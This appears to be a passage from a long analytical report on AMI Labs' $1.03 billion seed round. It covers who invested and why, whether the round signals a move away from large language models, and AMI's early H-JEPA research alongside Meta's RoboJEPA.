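Singapore's government is more likely to care about expertise than about twenty jobs. If each job cost $500,000 a year, AMI would spend $10 million a year there, too little to matter to the economy of a rich city of six million people. At the time, the government was setting up a National AI Council under the prime minister. The Economic Development Board, which persuades foreign companies to open offices in the country, published its version of the LeCun interview on its website. A famous laboratory, even a tiny one, helps the agency attract others.

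AMI plans to develop its Singapore office in two phases, The Star reported. Staff will first do research and build computing infrastructure with the other offices, and will later help industrial partners use the technology. Singapore would gain most from the later work, because LeCun intends to publish much of AMI's research and release some of its models, and anyone could read the papers without investing. A port operator, for example, would still need help making the models work with its cranes, and that help would be easier to get from staff nearby.

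SBVA promises to connect AMI with Korean industry in a similar way, but AMI has no office in Korea. If Singaporean companies get working trials sooner than Korean ones, that would suggest that having researchers nearby matters more than an investor's introductions.

### Shorooq and the Gulf's state funds

Shorooq, a venture firm in Abu Dhabi, is AMI's only known investor from the Gulf. It joined the round as the representative from the Middle East and North Africa but did not lead it, according to SceneNow's *Shorooq Backs $1B Startup AMI Labs* (2026). "Representative" does not mean an official role here, since Shorooq is a private firm investing through its own funds. AMI's launch notice does not name Shorooq.

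Shorooq manages about $1 billion, and its backers include four of the region's largest state investors, according to the French Tech Journal's tracker: Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and ADQ, Qatar's QIA and Saudi Arabia's PIF. Money from three governments may therefore have reached AMI, though in very small amounts. If Shorooq invested $10 million, it would own 0.22% of AMI. If PIF had supplied a fifth of the fund Shorooq used, PIF's indirect share would be 0.04%, worth $2 million.

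The state funds also left the decision to Shorooq's managers, so their involvement is little evidence of what Gulf governments think of world models. These funds could have afforded a much larger direct stake, but none of them is a known shareholder. They may have declined, or AMI may never have asked them. AMI may also have preferred not to have foreign governments as direct shareholders, since it hopes to sell to European hospitals and aerospace companies.

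Shorooq probably invested because a share of Europe's most famous seed round could rise in value and would impress both founders and future limited partners. The Gulf has oil refineries, ports and desalination plants that could use AMI's models, but AMI has no office in the region and no announced customer there. Pasqal has a closer connection to Gulf industry, as EY lists Wa'ed Ventures, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco, among Pasqal's shareholders.

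### Is AMI a European alternative?

LeCun has presented AMI as a European, and specifically French, alternative to US and Chinese AI giants, according to Hawley (2026) in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* uses the phrase "third path", and the Dutch site IO+ covered the company in its series "The European Alternative". The idea appealed to investors. HV Capital sees AI as Europe's chance to balance the US and Asia, and daphni's founder, Pierre-Éric Leibovici, told Hawley that AMI could be the first European company to match the size of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. AMI would have to become more than 200 times as valuable just to reach $1 trillion.

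AMI is fairly clearly independent of China, since none of the 26 investors it named is Chinese. Its independence from the United States is more doubtful. Twelve of the investors are European, but seven are American, including Nvidia and two of the five co-leads. Global Finance described the investors as a mix of "European heavyweights", "US behemoths" and "Asian giants", which is more accurate than calling the round European.

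Only Hiro's and SBVA's amounts are public, so nobody outside the deal knows how much came from each country. The American share could vary widely:

- If Greycroft, Bezos Expeditions and Nvidia each paid as much as Hiro, they supplied 17% of the round.
- If each of them paid $150 million, they supplied 44%.

Even complete figures would leave some doubt, because a European venture fund can manage money for an American pension fund.

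However, a company's independence depends on who makes its decisions, and minority investors usually don't. If the three American investors had supplied 44% of the round, they would still own only about 10% of AMI. The founders and other early owners kept 77%, and may also hold shares with ten votes each. AMI is also a French company. If its work counts as strategic, which is likely for advanced AI, a buyer from outside Europe would need the economy ministry's permission to take control, whether or not Bpifrance owned any shares.

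In *AMI Labs non-US non-China AI alternative*, Sacra predicts that AMI's Paris base will help it win customers. A European hospital or aerospace company may find it easier to approve a supplier in Paris than a large American cloud company, partly for legal reasons. Buyers care where a supplier is based, but they don't always insist on a European one. Bpifrance, for example, uses Amazon, Microsoft and Google for some of its computing. Caudoux told the inquiry that Bpifrance requires them to store its data in Europe, encrypts everything and keeps the keys on its own servers, so the American government couldn't read the data even if it had access to the machines.

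In the question he was answering, Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament leading the inquiry's work, had separately objected that combining European money with American technology still leaves Europe dependent on that technology. AMI is nearly the reverse, a French company whose technology is funded partly with American money. By her standard it would do better than Bpifrance's own cloud arrangements, although it will still depend on American chips.

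The case for independence is weaker when it comes to staff. More of the team members with known locations work in New York than in Paris, and LeCun has both French and American citizenship and planned to stay in New York. *Who's behind AMI Labs* reports that he told MIT Technology Review AMI would be "a global company" headquartered in Paris, a more modest description than "European alternative". The New York office could also bring part of AMI's business under American law, which would weaken the legal reassurance that Sacra expects customers to feel.

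Publishing the models would protect customers better than any mix of shareholders could. LeCun has warned that relying on a few closed models endangers technological sovereignty and diversity of views, according to Swiss Business School (2026). A hospital that has downloaded an open model can run it on its own computers and keep using it no matter who later buys AMI. American and Chinese companies could download it too, so Europe would gain independence but no advantage over them. AMI may become less open once its models are worth a lot of money. Hawley points out that this happened at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral.

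Founder control doesn't guarantee that AMI will stay European. LeBrun sold both VirtuOz and Wit.ai to American buyers, and World Labs, which also had a famous scientist in charge, has agreed to join AMD. AMI's European venture funds would have much the same reason as its American ones to accept a generous offer from a large American company, because they all have to return cash to their limited partners. The founders could refuse, and the French government might block the sale. A European customer that doesn't want to rely on either could ask AMI for a contract that lets it keep running the models after a takeover.

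## What do the famous individuals and small investors add?

AMI's launch notice names seven individual investors. One, Xavier Niel, controls a cloud company that could sell to AMI. The other six (Eric Schmidt, Mark Cuban, Tim and Rosemary Berners-Lee, Jim Breyer and Mark Leslie) have no such obvious business reason to invest. None of them is known to have explained the investment, so any guess about their motives has to start from what they did and said before it.

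### The famous individuals

Cuban comes closest to explaining why he invested. He sold an internet broadcaster to Yahoo in 1999 and later invested in startups on the television show *Shark Tank*. In February 2026, a few weeks before AMI's announcement, he argued on X that AI would not replace many workers soon, partly because it can't predict the consequences of its actions. *Mark Cuban says AI won’t take your job anytime soon* (Fore, 2026) reports his example of a toddler who pushes a sippy cup off a high chair and learns from the parents' reaction. Cuban wrote that agents "can tell you the sippy cup will fall" but have no idea what happens after that.

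This sounds a lot like LeCun's case for world models, and Cuban held the view well before AMI existed. In 2024 he told Wired that smart puppies were smarter than AI and that "wisdom doesn't come with text" (Berger, 2024, *Mark Cuban says his puppy is 'smarter than AI is today'*).

But Cuban grants that existing AI can predict the fall. He thinks it fails to predict the parents' reaction, and a model that learns physics from video may be no better at that. In 2024 he also expected that AI wouldn't be able to watch a video and understand the situation until at least late 2034. LeCun's timetable implies fairly general systems by about 2031. Cuban may have become more optimistic, or he may think AMI will be slower than LeCun says but still worth the price.

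Mark Cuban is the only individual AMI listed among its "strategic backers", and the company did not say what his strategic role would be. His online pharmacy, Cost Plus Drugs, might help AMI meet drug companies, but neither business has announced any joint work. He has no known earlier tie to LeCun or Meta.

Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-founded the venture firm Innovation Endeavors in 2010 and also invests personally. The Information's *Insider List*, an old, undated ranking of executives who invest in startups, credited him with 63 investments, so his backing of AMI alone doesn't reveal much. In 2024 he also backed World Labs, which builds a different kind of world model, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. His AMI stake therefore seems to reflect an interest in world models more than a preference for JEPA. He has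 no known earlier tie to LeCun, and Google spent years competing with Meta for AI researchers.

Breyer, a venture capitalist, led the first institutional funding round of Facebook, now Meta, in 2005 and joined its board, according to his firm, Breyer Capital. LeCun joined the company in 2013, the year Breyer left the board, so they are unlikely to have worked together there.

Breyer may also own shares in World Labs. The startup database Employbl lists him as an investor, but it isn't a reliable source, because two of the people it names as World Labs founders aren't among the four founders Silicon UK pictured.

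Leslie is the least famous of the six and has the clearest link to LeCun's university. He was the founding chief executive of Veritas Software, which grew from 12 employees to 6,000 and from $95,000 in annual revenue to $1.5 billion while he ran it. An undated NYU profile, *Mark Leslie*, describes him as a trustee of New York University, where LeCun and AMI's chief science officer, Saining Xie, both teach. Trustees of a large university don't know every professor, but Leslie also works with NYU's institute for entrepreneurs, which makes it more likely that he met a professor who was starting a company.

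Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web in 1989, invested in AMI jointly with his wife, Rosemary. They have no known earlier tie to LeCun or Meta. LeCun's promise to publish much of AMI's research may have appealed to them, since the web spread partly because anyone could use it without paying for a licence.

### Why a famous name is weak evidence

AMI has not disclosed how much any of the six invested. For someone worth $5 billion, $1 million is the same share of wealth as $100 is for a household with $500,000, so a billionaire could invest that much after one interesting conversation. The Berners-Lees are probably much less rich, so the same sum would be stronger evidence of their confidence in AMI.

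Both sides also gain publicity. The investor becomes associated with a Turing Award winner, and the company gets a name that newspaper readers recognise. The French Tech Journal's timeline of AMI's history says the round was backed by Bezos, Nvidia, Samsung, Schmidt and more than 60 others, but doesn't name Greycroft, Cathay, Hiro or HV, which co-led the round.

Fame also seems to have influenced which investors AMI named in its launch notice. The notice includes Leslie and the Berners-Lees but leaves out Eurazeo, a French investment group that manages about €35 billion, and daphni, which may have made the second-largest investment of any French institution. Some funds may have preferred to make their own announcements, but AMI didn't choose the names by size of investment alone.

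None of the six is an AI researcher, either. World Labs' 2024 investors, by contrast, included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. They could judge the technical plan themselves, although they may have invested partly out of friendship or respect for the company's founder. An investment from a scientist of their standing would be better evidence for AMI than one from Cuban or Schmidt.

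### Have they opened any doors?

Well-known investors can be worth more to a startup than their money. Schmidt could call the head of almost any large technology company. Breyer has invested in Paige.AI, which uses AI to diagnose cancer, so he knows people in a field AMI wants to enter. Leslie may have the most relevant experience, because AMI will have to turn research into something customers buy. He also teaches entrepreneurship and sales at Stanford.

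There is no public sign that any of them has done this for AMI. Dana Settle of Greycroft is the only investor known to sit on the board, and AMI has not announced that any of the six has an advisory role or has introduced a customer.

The hiring record suggests that AMI found employees through its founders instead. The French Tech Journal gives the backgrounds of seven AMI employees who aren't founders. Five of them had worked, interned or done research at Meta, where most of the founders could have met them or asked a former colleague about them. A famous investor might still have helped persuade someone to accept an offer. Introductions usually happen in private, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the six haven't helped.

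### How a seed fund gets into a billion-dollar round

A startup, usually together with its lead investors, decides who may buy shares and how many. In a popular round, a small fund needs someone at the startup or among the lead investors who wants to include it. The London fund firstminute capital had known AMI's founders for years.

firstminute manages about $500 million and usually joins rounds of $2 million to $3 million. Suppose it invested $1 million in AMI, and compare that with $1 million in a startup worth $12 million after its round:

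- Ordinary startup: $1 million buys 8.3%, and the company must sell for $600 million to return $50 million.
- AMI: $1 million buys 0.022%, and the company must sell for about $226 billion to return $50 million.

The $50 million is a tenth of what firstminute manages, and the example ignores dilution from later share sales. A small stake in AMI could make a good profit, but it is very unlikely to matter much to the fund. firstminute may have paid more than $1 million, but this would still be true unless it paid many times that amount.

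Stothard, the firstminute investor who explained the decision to invest, gave the team as his first reason, writing that "in the end, venture is a people game." The firm had backed Nabla at the pre-seed stage and knew LeCun through Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. His second reason was that AMI could become one of the world's most important technology companies and be built in Europe.

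Stothard's third point was about the science. He said that a house cat can stalk a mouse, remember that it is still behind the sofa and time its pounce, while an LLM can do none of this. LeCun has long used cats to make the same argument, so the example suggests that firstminute found him persuasive but doesn't show that it checked his claims independently. Stothard also cited an Nvidia estimate that the market for AI in the physical world is worth $100 trillion, which is close to the world economy's annual output. The figure makes sense only as the size of the industries that AI might enter, and AMI's revenue would be a tiny part of it. Nvidia sells chips for this market, so it has good reason to give a high estimate.

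Another venture firm, 20VC, also has a stake because of an old relationship. Its general partner Julien Codorniou met LeBrun about 20 years ago and had invested in Nabla at the pre-seed stage. Four investors, including Cathay and HV, were therefore backing LeBrun for a second time.

Among the other small investors, the French firm Serena made contact through LeCun's LinkedIn posts about open-source software. Simon Dawlat, who runs the marketing-software company Batch, also invested and introduced his fellow entrepreneur Adrien Aumont to AMI.

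C4 Ventures, a European firm that mentions no earlier tie to the founders, gave more weight to the technology. Its partner Valère Rames praised "a genuine architectural shift beyond incremental LLM optimization", along with the scientific leadership and a credible plan for practical uses. AMI was the second investment of C4's third fund, which began in September 2025. C4 probably chose carefully, since early investments help define a new fund, but it did not publish the amount it invested or any technical test.

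### United Founders and pooled money

United Founders is a venture fund in the portfolio of the Czech investment group Rockaway Capital. It launched in November 2025 with €30 million and planned to reach €80 million within a year, according to Sifted's *Quantum Systems, Rohlik join 100+ top execs in new €80m fund* (2025). More than 100 company founders and executives from 26 countries had promised to advise the startups it backs, and 31 of them had also put in money.

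The fund's two general partners, Rockaway and the Czech entrepreneur Vít Horký, committed €17 million, according to Rockaway Capital's *United Founders is committing €80 million and thousands of founder hours* (2025). If the first €30 million included that money, the 31 founders and any other investors supplied the remaining €13 million, at most about €420,000 per founder on average.

The fund pools all of this money. Its managers choose the startups and sign the documents, so AMI deals with one shareholder instead of dozens. A founder who contributed €100,000 owns a share of everything the fund buys. They can't choose to own only AMI, and probably had no say in the decision to invest.

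Maxime Paradis, the fund's managing partner for Paris and Zurich, announced the AMI stake. Two days after the launch, Rockaway Capital described it as a strategic investment in a project meant to "restore Europe’s technological pride" and make its infrastructure independent of American technology giants. That description is odd because Nvidia and Jeff Bezos own part of the company. Rockaway also said that United Founders was the only investor from Central and Eastern Europe. It did not say why world models should work or how much the fund had paid.

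Sifted reported that United Founders would invest up to €1 million at a time. If it kept to that limit, it supplied at most 0.11% of AMI's round and owns at most about 0.025% of the company. The fund promised at launch to find startups "months before other investors even bother", whereas AMI may have had more attention from investors than any other startup in Europe. But like Hiro, the fund was still raising money in March, and taking part in a record round would help with that.

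Paradis also runs Paradise Club, a separate group of angel investors. European Angel Summit's *Maxime Paradis* describes the club as a syndicate of more than 1,400 people who invest in startups and in larger companies that are rarely open to ordinary individuals. Members of a syndicate normally decide deal by deal whether to invest. The organiser often sets up a small company to buy the shares, so the syndicate again counts as only one shareholder in the startup.

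Suppose 50 angels each put €20,000 into such a company, which then buys €1 million of AMI shares. If the shares rise tenfold and the organiser keeps 20% of the profit, a common arrangement, the angels receive €8.2 million, or €164,000 each. They would have received €200,000 each if they had bought the shares directly, but AMI is very unlikely to have accepted 50 separate investments of €20,000. It is not known whether Paradise Club members bought AMI shares this way.

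The three angel investors in Better Angle also pooled their money, on a smaller scale. The Peugeots, another wealthy French family with a link to AMI, took part through an investment business called 1st Kind.

### Why AMI let them in

AMI didn't need the small investors' money. If 50 of them put in €500,000 each, they supplied €25 million, or 2.8% of the round, which a single large investor could easily have covered.

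Loyalty is the most likely reason some of them were included. LeBrun's earlier backers took a risk on him when he had less to show, and refusing them a small stake in his most sought-after company would have been unkind and perhaps unwise, since he may need them again. Other angels have customers who could be useful to AMI. Antoine Loron's company, Hublo, works with more than 6,000 healthcare facilities, some of which might one day try software based on AMI's models.

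Many small investors also announced their stakes, which gave AMI free advertising among founders and engineers it might want to hire. New names kept appearing for months. A later update from The French Tech Journal added seven investors, six of them based in the United States, bringing its list to almost 90. One of the six, 2077 Ventures, specialises in areas including world models and robotics, so it could perhaps introduce AMI to young companies that might use its technology.

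In the same example, the 50 investors would together own about 0.6% of AMI, so they would have very little control. The main drawback is paperwork, which will return with every funding round. French law lets a majority of shareholders approve a new share issue, but the rights that venture investors ask for usually need the consent of all or nearly all the owners, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). If each owner has a 97% chance of returning the documents on time, ten owners will all do so 74% of the time. With 70 owners, that falls to 12%.

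AMI can reduce the problem by getting small investors to agree in advance to follow the majority, or by asking them to invest through a pooled company. It may also have to pay some of the investors' legal bills, which French startups usually cover up to an agreed limit. AMI can easily afford this with a billion dollars in the bank, but the time involved matters more because the company is so small.

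If AMI sold small investors ordinary shares, as many French startups do, the agreement they signed is their only protection, according to Chambers. Ordinary shares can still suit French angels because they can't hold legally defined preference shares in the PEA, a savings plan with tax advantages.

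## Was the round a vote against large language models?

Several of AMI's smaller investors used LeCun's arguments when they announced their stakes. firstminute compared an LLM unfavourably with a house cat, and C4 praised AMI for going beyond small improvements to LLMs. Such statements make it easy to read the whole round as investors agreeing with LeCun, as Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) does, with a headline in which AMI stakes $1.03 billion "Against Large Language Models".

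LeCun makes two claims, and an investor could accept one without the other. The first is that LLMs will never reach real intelligence. In a lecture that Fortune (2026) quoted in May, he said they "fool us into thinking they are smart" but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". The second is that world models will do better there. He defines a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

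AMI's shares could pay off on the second claim alone. Someone can expect LLMs to write most of the world's software and still doubt they will ever drive a forklift well. The co-leads' published reasons are mostly of this kind. Cathay Capital's Denis Barrier hoped, in the firm's announcement, for "systems that reason about cause and effect" in the physical world. Greycroft wrote about sensors and machines. Both describe a market that chatbots barely serve, which is different from predicting that chatbots will fail.

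### AMI backers that also own LLM developers

The investors' other investments are better evidence of their views on large language models than what they wrote. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round three weeks after AMI's. Nvidia put in $30 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026), and Temasek also invested (Tarre, *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $30 billion in February, the month before AMI's round, with Temasek and Nvidia taking part (Anthropic, 2026). It raised another $65 billion in May, with money from Temasek and Samsung (Anthropic, 2026).

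Mistral, the leading French LLM developer, raised €3 billion in September. Samsung Electronics led that round, and several existing shareholders added money, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Nvidia and Bpifrance already owned shares a year earlier, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Putting these lists next to AMI's gives seven investors in common:

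| AMI backer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | March 2026, $30 billion | February 2026 | By September 2025, and again in September 2026 |
| Temasek | March 2026 | February and May 2026 | – |
| Samsung | – | May 2026 | September 2026, as leader |
| Eric Schmidt | – | – | September 2026, through his family office, Hillspire |
| Bpifrance | – | – | By September 2025, and again in September 2026 |
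| Headline | – | – | September 2026, already a shareholder |
| Eurazeo | – | – | September 2026, already a shareholder |

The first five investors are in AMI Labs' launch notice, while Headline and Eurazeo are from the wider group of backers. A dash means only that the investor is missing from these lists. Xavier Niel, for example, isn't on Mistral's September list, but that list covers only that round's investors, so he could own shares he acquired earlier.

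All seven invested in an LLM developer after AMI's round. If they had backed AMI because they thought LLMs were a dead end, they probably wouldn't have bought more of Anthropic or Mistral a few months later. However, large institutions like Bpifrance and Eurazeo invest through separate funds, so the people who chose AMI may have had no say over Mistral. For the same reason, the AMI stake doesn't necessarily reflect the whole institution's opinion.

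Jeff Bezos has a large indirect interest in LLMs through Amazon, which he founded and still partly owns. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, although Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon also put $5 billion into Anthropic's May round. If Bezos owns 8% of Amazon, his share of the $20 billion without those conditions is $1.6 billion, more than AMI's entire round. Qatar's QIA also has a more direct interest in LLMs than in AMI. It bought Anthropic shares in February, while its only known link to AMI is as a backer of Shorooq.

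OpenAI's round and Anthropic's two rounds totaled $217 billion in four months, about 210 times what AMI raised. Some of that money was conditional, and investors had promised some of it earlier, but even after any reasonable adjustment, the total doesn't suggest that investors were leaving LLMs.

The four venture firms that co-led AMI's round are on none of these lists. Their absence could reflect doubts about LLMs, but they also had less choice, because a firm that invests tens of millions at a time can buy only a very small stake in Anthropic and can't influence the company.

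### Why back an approach that will probably fail?

An investor who gives AMI a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $50 billion can justify the March price on its own. The case is stronger for an investor who already owns a lot of LLM shares, because AMI would do best when those shares do badly. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of shares in LLM developers and adds $20 million of AMI:

- LLMs keep winning (90% likely): the LLM shares rise to $1.5 billion and the AMI stake is worth nothing.
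- World models take over (10% likely): the LLM shares fall to $500 million and the AMI stake is worth about $220 million.

On average the AMI stake is worth $22 million, slightly more than it cost. It also recovers $200 million of the $500 million the fund would lose if LeCun turned out to be right. With only an 8% chance of success, the average falls to about $18 million, but the fund might still buy the stake to limit that loss. Homeowners similarly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim, without believing that their house will burn down.

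These numbers are invented and don't account for dilution or the years of waiting. They also apply only if one approach wins at the other's expense. Both could succeed, in which case the stake would still make money but wouldn't work as insurance.

Luke Alvarez of Hiro Capital told Tech.eu that his firm didn't see much opportunity "at this point" in competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI for language and code. This sounds like the clearest vote against LLMs, and Hiro may well share LeCun's scientific view, since LeCun advises the firm. But Alvarez was answering a question about where to invest, and price and competition are enough to explain his answer.

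Hiro's largest investment, €50 million or about $58 million, would buy 0.006% of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion. For a tenfold gain, Anthropic would have to be worth nearly $10 trillion, and AMI about $45 billion before dilution. A new LLM startup would be cheaper than Anthropic but would have to take customers from it. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. A European fund could reasonably decline to back such a startup and still believe that LLMs will change the world.

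Alvarez also expects Hiro to make no more investments in developers of world models, even though it had just put a tenth of its planned fund into one of them, AMI. His first remark therefore shouldn't be read as a judgment on the science of LLMs.

Some founders seem to be making a similar calculation. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he left Brown University to start a world-model company, Overworld. He told O'Brien that fundamental LLM research was basically over and that "now it's just applications". He was complaining that the field had become less interesting to a researcher, which can happen even when the technology works.

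### Other world-model rounds

AMI is one of several well-funded companies trying to build world models, and their approaches differ a lot. World Labs has raised more in total than AMI, with about $1 billion announced in February 2026 on top of $230 million from 2024. According to VentureBeat, it builds scenes from Gaussian splats, millions of tiny particles that form a three-dimensional space. This suits a designer who wants to walk through a room. AMI's models produce a compressed prediction that a person can't view directly but a machine can use to choose its next action.

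| Company | What it is working on | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Compressed predictions for planning | March 2026 | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional spaces | 2024 and February 2026 | $230 million, then about $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Simulations of the physical world | June 2026 | €267 million, about $309 million |
| General Intuition | Models trained on video-game clips | June 2026 | $320 million |
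| Emulate | World models, by former Google researchers | In talks, September 2026 | Up to $700 million |
| Embo | Models for humanoid robots that learn from internet video | November 2026 | $110 million |

Emulate is the most useful comparison for AMI's price. Three former members of Google DeepMind's world-model team founded it in August. By mid-September, it was in advanced talks to sell shares at a pre-money valuation of $3 billion, according to Bloomberg, or $3.7 billion, according to the Financial Times (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). AMI's pre-money valuation was $3.5 billion. Emulate's terms could still change, and no report has confirmed that the deal closed. If it closed near those figures, investors valued a month-old company without LeCun about as highly as AMI.

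AMI's backers have spread their money across these designs. *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's venture arm joined the Embo round. It had already joined Odyssey's. Bezos Expeditions owns part of General Intuition, and Schmidt backed World Labs. These investors evidently think some world model may be valuable but don't know which one.

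AMI no longer holds the European seed record. On 27 April, 48 days after AMI's announcement, the London company Ineffable Intelligence announced a $1.1 billion seed round at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) still called that round Europe's largest. AMI's round therefore ranks third in the world at best, behind those of Ineffable and Thinking Machines Lab.

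Ineffable is also betting on something other than LLMs, though it isn't a world-model company in LeCun's sense. Its founder, David Silver, used to lead work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. He wants a system that learns by trial and error without human data, whereas an LLM starts by imitating what people have written. But Ineffable's investors don't look like opponents of LLMs either. Sequoia Capital co-led the round, according to Quartz (2026). Sequoia had bought OpenAI shares the month before, and it helped lead Anthropic's round the month after.

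The three largest seed rounds went to companies led by Mira Murati, Silver and LeCun. All three had held senior posts at leading AI companies, but they have different technical plans. Investors seem to have been paying mainly for a stake in whatever a famous researcher did next, as Greycroft more or less admitted about AMI.

AMI, World Labs, Ineffable, Odyssey, General Intuition and Embo together raised about $3.9 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of the $217 billion raised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Including the $12 billion that Bezos's Prometheus raised in June brings the share to about 7%. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that investors see the alternatives as an addition to LLMs and have not moved money out of LLMs to fund them.

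### H-JEPA

AMI still has no product that could test LeCun's claims. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI's papers are the best public evidence of its progress, and the most important so far came out in October.

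*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in earlier JEPA models, which plan a long task one small movement at a time. Small prediction errors build up, and the number of possible action sequences becomes enormous. LeCun and Rabbat are among the paper's five authors.

In H-JEPA's stack of world models, the bottom one turns camera images into compressed descriptions and predicts a short step ahead. Each higher model works from the descriptions below it and looks twice as far ahead per step, so one step at the third level covers four at the first. During training, each level tries to minimise:

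Loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

The prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted description and the actual one. SIGReg is a penalty that keeps the descriptions of different scenes from becoming identical. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

To carry out a task, the system works from the top down:

1. It receives a picture of the goal.
2. The top level looks for a rough sequence of moves that should end close to the goal.
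3. The first state in that plan becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements.
4. The robot makes some of those movements, and the system looks again and makes a new plan.

The best results came from Visual AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze using images. The robot reached the goal in 18% of attempts with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three. A fourth level lowered this to 63%. Planning also took less computing with three levels than with one.

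The robot's legs swing quickly, while its position in the maze changes slowly. The higher levels dropped information about the legs and kept the position, although nobody had specified which mattered. That helps because the goal is a place. The bottom level also encodes the legs, and almost every distant spot in the maze registered there as equally far from the goal, so that distance couldn't be used to measure progress.

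Zhang and colleagues also tested the two ideas behind the improvement separately. When they used the top level only to measure distance to the goal and did all the planning at the bottom level, the success rate was 22%. When they kept the intermediate targets but used the same kind of description at every level, the success rate was a little over half of H-JEPA's. Most of the gain therefore depended on combining the two ideas.

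According to VentureBeat, LeCun told Newsweek that people can control systems like this by giving them goals, because "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But a system can pursue a goal without reaching it, as the maze showed.

The method worked less well in a simulation where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. Two levels helped, but three performed poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper level properly. A factory whose tasks last only a few seconds might have the same problem.

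Zhang and colleagues then used DROID, a collection of videos of people remotely operating real robot arms in many different rooms. The basic single-level model scored zero. It had learned to describe the room, which is easy to predict because it doesn't move, and had ignored the arm. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to work out which action occurred between two successive moments. Adding a second level improved the plans. They tested the plans only by comparing them with the recorded movements of the human-operated arms, and they name a test on a physical robot as the next step.

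### RoboJEPA

A larger JEPA, RoboJEPA, has already controlled a real robot, but it belongs to Meta. The French Tech Journal presents it as part of AMI's research programme, but the affiliations listed in the paper are Meta's laboratory FAIR and three research centres in Quebec, not AMI. There is a personal connection, because the lead author, Artem Zholus, advised the H-JEPA team on robot data. RoboJEPA is therefore evidence for the design that LeCun developed at Meta, but it doesn't show that AMI is ahead in using it. Meta has released the trained models, so both AMI and its competitors can build on them.

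Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, wanted to know whether robot world models improve as predictably with size as LLMs do. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including about 6,700 hours of recorded actions. Every predictor used the same encoder. The prediction error, L, followed this curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

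C is the amount of computing used in training, and E is the error that would remain however much computing the researchers added. They estimated A, α and γ from the data. They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. On real robot recordings, its predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for a simpler formula.

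A reliable curve is valuable to investors because it lets a company estimate how much the next $100 million of computing will improve its models. LLM developers have had such curves since 2020. In this one, the remaining error E was about 0.2, and the largest models were already close to it, so more computing alone would add little with the same data and training method. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered E, so the limit isn't a fixed property of JEPA.

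The team also tested the models on a real robot arm and ran two vision-language-action models on the same tasks. Such models extend the technology behind LLMs so that a system can take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The two in the test, π0-FAST and π0.5, come from Physical Intelligence, another of Bezos's investments. The success rates were:

| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it elsewhere |
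|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA won the two simpler tasks easily and lost the hardest one, which is also the closest to useful work. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. A picture of the finished task gives a robot more exact information than a sentence. The π models had extra training on data from this type of robot setup, and that data contains many examples of picking and placing but few of the word "lift". Their scores of 0% and 12% may reflect limited vocabulary more than a poor grasp of physics.

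RoboJEPA is also slow. It needs several seconds and a cluster of graphics chips to make a plan, because it has to simulate many possible futures before choosing one. This is still much faster than planning with a model that generates every pixel. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, puts an earlier Meta JEPA at about 16 seconds per action, against about four minutes for a pixel-based planner. A task of ten actions would take just under three minutes with the JEPA and 40 minutes with the pixel-based planner, and both are too slow for an assembly line.

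### Which approach will control robots better?

LLM-based systems have improved a lot since AMI's round. One measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, and that ARC Prize verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the score on the standard setup was 70.3%.

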